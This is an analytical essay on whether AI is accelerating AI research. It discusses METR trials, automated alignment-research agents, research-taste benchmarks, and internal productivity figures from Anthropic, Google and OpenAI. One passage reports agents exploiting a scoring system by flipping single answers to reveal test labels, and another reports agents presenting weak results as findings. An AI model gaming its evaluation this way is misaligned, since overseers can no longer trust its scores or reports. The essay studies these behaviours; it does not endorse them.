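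Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from this. A developer on a small new project, or in unfamiliar code, might well have been faster with AI. The lasting result is the gap between how fast developers believed they were and their measured speed, which is a reason for caution about laboratory staff's estimates of their own uplift.

### Why the follow-up lost its signal

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 per cent less.

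| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast for the first trial | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Developers' own forecast | −24% | |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured, late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured, late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

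Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data alone don't establish a speed-up. METR still thinks AI probably saved these developers time, and more than the trial measured, because the trial didn't include the people and tasks that AI would help most.

Anyone who joins such a trial has to accept doing about half of the submitted tasks without AI, which is a bigger sacrifice the more AI helps. Some developers refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those METR surveyed said they had withheld some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

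Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI doesn't help with six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. With AI, the ten tasks take 14 hours instead of 20, a saving of 30 per cent. If the developer leaves two of those four out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 19 per cent, and leaving out all four reduces it to zero. As AI improves, developers have more reason to leave such tasks out, so a trial of this kind could show a flat trend while the real benefit was rising.

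Reweighting the data can correct for only part of this, because it cannot recover the results of developers who never joined. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reweights the data and estimates speed-ups of 5 to 25 per cent, depending on the tasks and developers, using values that its author deliberately chose to lean high.

Agents also make time per task harder to interpret, because a developer can start one on a task and do something else while it works. Suppose three tasks would each take two hours by hand. Three agents work on them at the same time and finish in two hours, and each task needs 20 minutes of the developer's attention. Measured from start to finish, each task still takes two hours, so AI saves nothing. Measured by the developer's attention, each task goes six times as fast. Measured by output, the developer finishes three tasks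 in the time of one. Time per task was a sensible measure when people did one thing at a time, but with agents the result depends on whether developers record the whole time a task took or only the time they spent on it.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the recent speed-up as material and the trial method as now unreliable. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same tasks. It could also randomize AI use by developer instead of by task. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part.

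Neither trial involved AI researchers, who do much besides programming. If a researcher spends half the day coding, cutting coding time by 18 per cent frees 9 per cent of the day. Even a fairly large effect on programmers could therefore be hard to see in the pace of research.

### Agents on problems with a score

Tests of agents working alone have produced much larger effects. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem from alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents had to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker model that makes many mistakes. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

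A method's score was the share of a performance gap that it recovered. If the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the strong model would get 80 per cent after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70 per cent recovers half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23 per cent. The agents recovered 97 per cent within five days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

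That comparison favours the agents. The two people adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, had many more working hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents exploited the scoring by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose or fell, which revealed the correct label for that test question. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the agents' tricks.

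The agents' discoveries still carried over to some new settings. Their best method, developed on data about which chat replies people prefer, also worked on mathematics and coding problems. Another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise, though they suspect they failed to adapt the method properly.

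In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, a wider range of problems in August. Teams of five agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts). Each method was limited to about half an hour of training on one chip, and an automatic check disqualified any method that damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for a test of whether models exploit badly specified goals. All ten methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

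For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Anthropic's summary says that agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception and people closed 20 per cent, but the best human idea closed more than half.

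The two experiments had different results on whether agents need human guidance. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents made faster progress when people gave each of them a different broad direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a specific human idea and 30 without one, and both groups did about equally well. The newer model in Chen and colleagues' experiment may have needed less help, or a broad direction may be more useful than a specific idea.

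Chen and colleagues also tested something closer to the feedback loop by having Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. A weaker model did a useful part of the work of training a stronger one, although the test covered only the ten behaviours and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success.

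Other tests of research engineering also have automatic scores, which agents can use to check whether their last change helped. RE-Bench compares agents with experts on seven machine-learning problems under time limits, and in PostTrainBench, agents try to improve small language models within a fixed time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys such work. In tests of this kind, agents have now beaten expert results at speeding up the training of a GPT-2-class model and at improving the software that runs automated experiments. Improving that software creates a small feedback loop, because the software helps agents do more research.

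### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE*, a benchmark released by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, tests whether models can choose what to work on next as experienced researchers would. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Models then had to predict which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would be right 77 per cent of the time.

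Guessing gets half of the pairs right. The best model, Fable 5, did 10 points better, and people would do about 27 points better. On 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent nineteen times out of twenty, so Fable 5 barely beat chance and none of the other models clearly did. With so few pairs, a slow improvement from 50 to 55 per cent would be undetectable.

Some of the models' mistakes were crude. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it could reason for longer, so some of the gap may come from too little reasoning.

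In the unfiltered data, when researchers first scored the proposals alone, other researchers agreed with their preferences only 53 per cent of the time. The 77 per cent figure covers only pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. Experts may have no shared answer to many everyday choices between projects, which would leave a model nothing to match. TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the chosen project would have succeeded.

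### Six days on an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on whole research projects. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so it could not look up the answers. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for running the model, more credit for experiments, and access to the web. The original authors, who had worked on the same question for months, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

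The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors' own. They then tested these ideas on small datasets that they picked by hand or made up, and reported the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and left more than half of the model credit unspent.

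The agents also had their drafts reviewed by AI dozens of times. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, so some AI systems could evidently recognise bad research. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and did not use the criticism to design a better study.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not specific to one model. Both companies have released stronger models since. Agents also fell short in Owen and Bye's test, where they achieved 15 per cent of a human technique's gain.

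Some AI-written papers have passed peer review, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, and the results implied that a second review would reject about half of the accepted papers.

The length and messiness of the work do not seem to be the main obstacle. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same project, CRUX, in which an agent built an iPhone app, took it through Apple's forms and review, and published it in the App Store. That job had many awkward steps but a clear end. The research agents had to decide for themselves when a question was answered, and they stopped too early.

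### How much poor judgement could hold research back

Agents can already carry out much research that they cannot yet judge well. This fits a gradual speedup, in which AI takes over programming and scored experiments while people still choose the questions and interpret the results. Kirgis and colleagues point out in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the slowest component limits overall progress. But none of these experiments measured what share of a project still needs human work, which sets the limit on overall speedup under Amdahl's law.

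A laboratory might also make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas. Wen and colleagues wonder whether research needs taste if a sufficiently varied search finds the same answers. Their agents could test an idea on small models in a few hours. Each method in the later experiment took half an hour to train, so 150 attempts would take 75 hours of training. If each attempt took a week, 150 would take nearly three years of training, and the laboratory would need a good reason for choosing one idea over another. Chen and colleagues expect this problem with failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

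People can also use their judgement once, to turn an open question into a problem with a score, and then let agents search for solutions. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. One good test could keep a large team of agents busy for a week. If a test is badly designed, agents are more likely to use the kind of tricks that Wen and colleagues' agents used, and someone has to notice them.

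Checking AI research is harder when even experts cannot easily tell whether a result is right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could then convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no agent tried to sabotage the work. To guard against this, people would have to check more as agents produced more, so the human share of the work could stop shrinking while the agents were still improving.

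## What AI companies and their staff report

AI companies have records of all their research, including every change to their code and every agent session, but they choose which records to publish. In January 2026, CSET said the public evidence depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic and OpenAI have published much more since then.

### A 1 per cent saving at Google

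One of the first detailed records is Google DeepMind's paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which describes a coding agent that made its own successors cheaper to train. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs for the same task. Google's Gemini models propose changes to them, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. Because the scoring is automatic, the method works only on tasks where a computer can score the result.

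One such job was deciding how to divide large matrix multiplications to run efficiently on Google's chips. AlphaEvolve's solution made these operations 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, the operations must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time before the change. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning work to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing power.

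AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so using it to speed up Gemini's training created a complete but very weak feedback loop. A three-month training run would finish about a day earlier. The saving in staff time may have mattered more, because AlphaEvolve took days to do the kind of optimisation that used to take engineers months.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code. At Anthropic, the share was still in the low single digits in early 2025. Google is unlikely to have been that far ahead, so the two companies were probably counting different things.

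### Lines of code at Anthropic

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the lines that staff added to the company's shared code. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

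The two figures are hard to reconcile if people typed all the code that Claude didn't write. A fifth of eight times the 2024 output is 1.6 times that output, so each engineer would be writing 60 per cent more code by hand than in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. Anthropic says that its tracking misses some of Claude's code and that the remaining lines include files that other programs generate. Its leaders put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

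Shares of this kind are also a poor measure of growth once they are high, since output can double each time the human share halves. Output per engineer is a better measure. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Anthropic links the first upward bend to Claude's new ability to run code, instead of only suggesting code for an engineer to paste. It links the second to models that could work alone for longer. The move from tool to autonomous labour therefore appears as a steeper slope, though a rise from 2.5 to 5.8 times in three months would feel fairly sudden to the people reviewing the code.

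Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting program is, so the comparison between models matters more than the size of any one speedup.

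A test of judgement gave a weaker result. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But the researcher had chosen badly each time, so almost any different suggestion had a good chance of being preferred. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 per cent of the time.

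Faster coding has made human review a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change at Anthropic, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and many now build tools for keeping track of agents instead. The study also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a company-wide average, which also changes when the company hires different people, but employees may adopt a tool just when they have a lot of work that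 suits it.

### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers more than code. It rates tasks on a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating results.

Anthropic made its own, longer list. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

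| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | Levels 0 to 2 together: under 10% |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | About two thirds |
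| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | About 26% |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | 0% |

In February, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish these measures regularly.

Steady improvement could produce a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, even though such a rise looks like a threshold. If each task has an exact degree of automation, and these are spread around the average in a bell curve, the August figures imply an average of about 3.7, with most tasks within half a level of it. With the same spread, the February average was about 2.8. If the average rose by the same amount again by next February, Claude would lead or fully automate about 85 per cent of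 the work, and fully automate about a fifth. A chart of level 4 would show a slow start, a surge and a levelling off, even though the average had climbed at a constant rate.

The levels are not really evenly spaced, and the ratings have other problems. One Claude model judged another's work, and the task list dates from July, when agents had already changed what people at Anthropic did, so it includes work that people do only because agents made it easy.

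### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had already said that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*.

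Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour, about the same as each researcher running one agent day and night. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth of researchers by usage were using more than $7,000.

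But agents often needed help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so hours of agent work can't all be counted as independent labour. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents wrote, which fits OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities. That share alone would be weak evidence, though, because choosing a project can take far fewer words than writing the code for it.

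OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, when the company started counting. Its computing power grew a lot over that period, so AI doesn't explain the whole increase. Researchers also ask one another for less technical help now, which is a clearer sign of AI's effect. Posts in one of the main internal support channels have fallen, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than any of these figures.

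### From eight times the code to an uplift above two

Kwa, who works at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold figure to estimate labour uplift, though some of his colleagues disagree with the result. The constant-elasticity formula requires *g*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and outsiders can't observe it. They do know how much code comes out. If researchers divide their time as usefully as possible, code output rises by a factor of

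*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1),

where *U* is the uplift and σ is again the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. With *M* at 8 and half of the working day spent on coding before AI, the two formulas together give *g* and *U* for any σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed needed for 8 times the code | Share of the day now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
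| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 |

If coding can't easily replace other work, researchers spend a smaller share of their time on it as it gets faster. To produce eight times the code, they would then need coding to be enormously faster, which would leave them a lot of time for everything else. If coding can easily replace other work, they code nearly all day, and a modest speed-up is enough. The estimated uplift is about the same in both cases. This is partly luck, because eightfold is close to the 7.4-fold rise in output at which the estimate depends least on σ, the measure of how easily coding replaces other work.

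With perfect complements, code output could never more than double, so the eightfold rise rules that case out. Kwa considers any σ below 0.5 unlikely, because Anthropic's researchers would then have to spend hardly any time on coding.

The estimate is much more sensitive to how researchers spent their time before AI. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the uplift is 8 raised to the share of the day that coding used to take, so it exceeds 2 only if that share was more than a third. If coding took a quarter of the day, the uplift would be 1.7. Kwa keeps the share at one half throughout and says a fuller analysis should vary it.

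Kwa also gives reasons why the new code may be less valuable than the old. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's output by 1.83, the middle of that very uncertain range, cuts the uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and wordiness can hardly explain the later rise to 8 times.

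Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks, and code that redid all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. People may write such code because writing it has become fun. After accounting for such factors, his central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. With Redwood Research's weights, that would make overall AI progress about 1.4 times as fast.

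### What staff think AI adds

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift across all of their work in a March 2026 poll of 130 people. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The reported uplift is higher than Kwa's estimate, which assumes that AI helps only with code.

METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April. The median answer was that AI made their tasks three times as fast. The median answers to three separate questions about how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

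Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week with AI. She spends 30 hours on core research that would have taken 60 hours by hand. She spends the other ten on dashboards and small tools that would have taken 100 hours by hand but are worth only as much as ten hours of core research done by hand. She does 160 hours of work in 40, a fourfold gain in speed, but that work is worth only 70 hours of core research, a 1.75-fold gain in value.

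Anthropic reports a real case of this kind from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so it shouldn't count as four years of extra research. Anthropic tried to exclude such work from its poll by asking about projects that staff would have pursued anyway, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now.

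People also misjudge how long their work takes, as METR's trial with open-source developers showed, and hindsight doesn't seem to correct this. Respondents to the 2026 survey thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, about when the developers in the trial were taking 19 per cent longer when they used AI. The two groups did different work, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why one reported a gain while the other was slowed down.

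METR examined the seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and keen AI users may have been more likely to reply. METR advises companies to ask managers what their teams gain, since managers have less reason to be impressed by how fast a task felt.

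### Whether more delegation leads to a jump

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in September 2026 that delegation, automation, faster progress and recursive self-improvement are separate steps, and that even automating every research task would not cause a jump in progress. The companies' records support his claim that the steps are separate. OpenAI delegates three times as many hours as its researchers work, but people still intervene in much of that work. Anthropic's agents lead a quarter of the work, but the slowest steps may lie in the rest. Extra computing power could also explain faster progress, and even METR, with far better access to Anthropic's data, found that much of the data had several plausible interpretations. No task that Anthropic measured has reached level 5.

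New human work also keeps appearing. When Anthropic's employees couldn't read everything their agents wrote, they started building tools to monitor the agents, which had hardly been a task before. AI could therefore take over everything on the July 2026 list while people stayed busy with jobs that nobody had listed. Research would still be only partly automated, and there would be no reason to expect a jump.

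Anthropic answers that a jump isn't necessary. Most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at this. If people choose the directions and Claude does the rest, each person steers far more research than before, even if Claude never learns to choose directions well. Epoch AI adds that AI may not need to do every task on the list. For example, people write memos to share their results, but AI systems could communicate in other ways. I think this is a good reply to anyone who concludes from Narayanan's distinctions that the loop will stay weak, though the start would still be gradual, as he argues.

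The bottlenecks that companies report are a better argument for a jump, because removing the last human step helps more the longer agents have had to wait for it. Companies could measure these waits from their own logs. OpenAI's intervention figures are not enough, because they count how many tasks needed a person but not how long agents waited.

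## METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic trying to find out whether the work AI does there makes better models arrive sooner. Records of code and agent hours show only how much of that work there is. In its report, published on 5 November, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is the most direct evidence so far that the feedback loop has changed the pace of progress at a leading laboratory, although readers can't check most of it.

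### Eleven weeks of access

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw separate figures for the main training run and for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model.

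The scores of unreleased models were especially useful because people outside a company see only its launches and miss any unreleased model that is already helping to build the next one. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could instead date each model from the day it became available to most of Anthropic's employees. That put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so its findings about them rest on Anthropic's records and what staff said.

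METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

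Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. Anthropic said such information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could say where a redaction mattered to a conclusion, but it said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

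Mowshowitz thinks METR published only the part of its argument that it was allowed to, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Someone who saw all of the evidence could still reasonably disagree with METR about how much AI contributed.

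METR's access showed how much a public statement can leave out. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The version that METR read privately gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close to two it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in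 Anthropic's safety policy.

### How fast the scores rose

Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times the old rate. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to other work.

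The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. According to the reference note *Epoch AI*, Anthropic used Epoch AI's method, which treats benchmarks like exam questions of different difficulty and estimates each model's ability from its results. Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Because the internal and public data overlap little, AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ECI scores.

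In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index.

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An index point has no natural size, unlike a metre or a second. If the hardest tasks are much harder than the index assumes, a model that solves a few more of them has improved more than its score suggests, and a trend that looks straight on the index would bend upwards on a scale that corrected for this. So Yudkowsky's question to Christiano about what the vertical axis of such a graph would be still matters, even though researchers now have an index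 to put on it. The problem grows as models approach full marks on more of Anthropic's benchmarks, because their scores then depend on fewer and fewer hard tasks.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, so comparing the two could hide some of Anthropic's progress.

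Anthropic's research may also have been unusually slow in the period before October 2025. If its normal pace was 20 per cent higher than in those months, an acceleration by a factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. The public figures make some acceleration likely and a doubling plausible. METR is more confident in a doubling, partly because of evidence that Anthropic removed.

### Separating AI from other causes

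A growing input can explain an acceleration only if the input started to grow faster. If a company's training compute quadrupled every year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would have contributed equally to progress in both periods and couldn't explain why progress was faster in the second. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

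Causes other than AI are harder to rule out. METR thinks they probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. This estimate is subjective, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

AI's share of a speedup can change without changing the trend. Suppose progress was twice as fast as before in both late 2025 and late 2026. In late 2025, a new training method might have supplied 70 per cent of the extra pace and AI help 30 per cent. A year later, the method's gains could have faded while AI help grew, so that the method supplied 20 per cent and AI help 80 per cent. A chart of scores would show one straight line. To estimate the shares, METR had to look at other evidence, including staff numbers, AI use and the researchers' own accounts, and Anthropic removed many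 of the details.

Some of the interviews describe a plausible way for AI to raise the pace. One researcher said that some experiments previously didn't seem worth the day or two of coding they required, and that people now test many more ideas with AI's help. Other researchers gave different explanations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) counted 11 researchers quoted in METR's report. One of them ranked hiring first among the causes, and another ranked it in the top two. A third preferred a non-AI explanation that the report redacts.

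The most important remaining alternative explanation is an increase in compute for experiments. METR's confident statement is about training compute, and a company can give its researchers many more chips for testing ideas without growing its training runs any faster. Tadepalli argued that, once this extra compute is counted, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If he is right, AI still sped up Anthropic's progress, but by much less than METR's central estimates suggest.

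In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests, as a rival explanation for the whole change, that large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) may have sped up Anthropic's progress, as it had OpenAI's earlier. The best public scores started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates an acceleration of about 90 per cent to April 2024. But when nostalgebraist looked at each company separately, the 2024 change appeared in OpenAI's models and not in Anthropic's, whose pace roughly doubled only in late 2025.

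METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 fits this explanation quite well. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. OpenAI's faster trend stayed roughly straight after 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it, so a change of method can evidently raise a company's pace for a long time. Anthropic's continued fast progress a year later is therefore weak evidence that AI contributed to it. METR saw Anthropic's RL data and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but the public can't check how it reached that conclusion.

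### One jump or a steeper slope

A chart of Anthropic's public models is also consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic calculated that its best models had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of extra progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later but was less capable, was only about one point above the trend.

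A one-time jump in scores and a steeper slope can look similar at first but lead to very different forecasts. Suppose scores have been rising by 14 points a year. If one model adds an extra 6 points once, scores rise by 20 points that year, which looks like a 1.4-times speedup, and by 14 the next year. If the slope has doubled, scores rise by 28 points in both years. After two years, the forecasts differ by 22 points, more than a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

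METR's reply relies on the unreleased models. If Mythos Preview had been a single jump, later models should have improved at the old rate from a higher starting point, but they improved faster. Mowshowitz had always doubted the single-jump reading. He considered it valid for the public models, but he says the internal ones rule it out. The internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

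There may still have been a jump as well as a steeper slope. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. But if the slope steepened immediately, Mythos had almost no time to cause the change. Researchers need time to learn what a new model can do, and their discoveries then have to go into the training of the next one. dprkay guesses that improvements to the main training run take three to six months to show up in scores. An earlier model, such as Claude Opus 4.5, would therefore be a more likely cause. If the steeper slope instead starts ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview, it is 1.69 times the old one.

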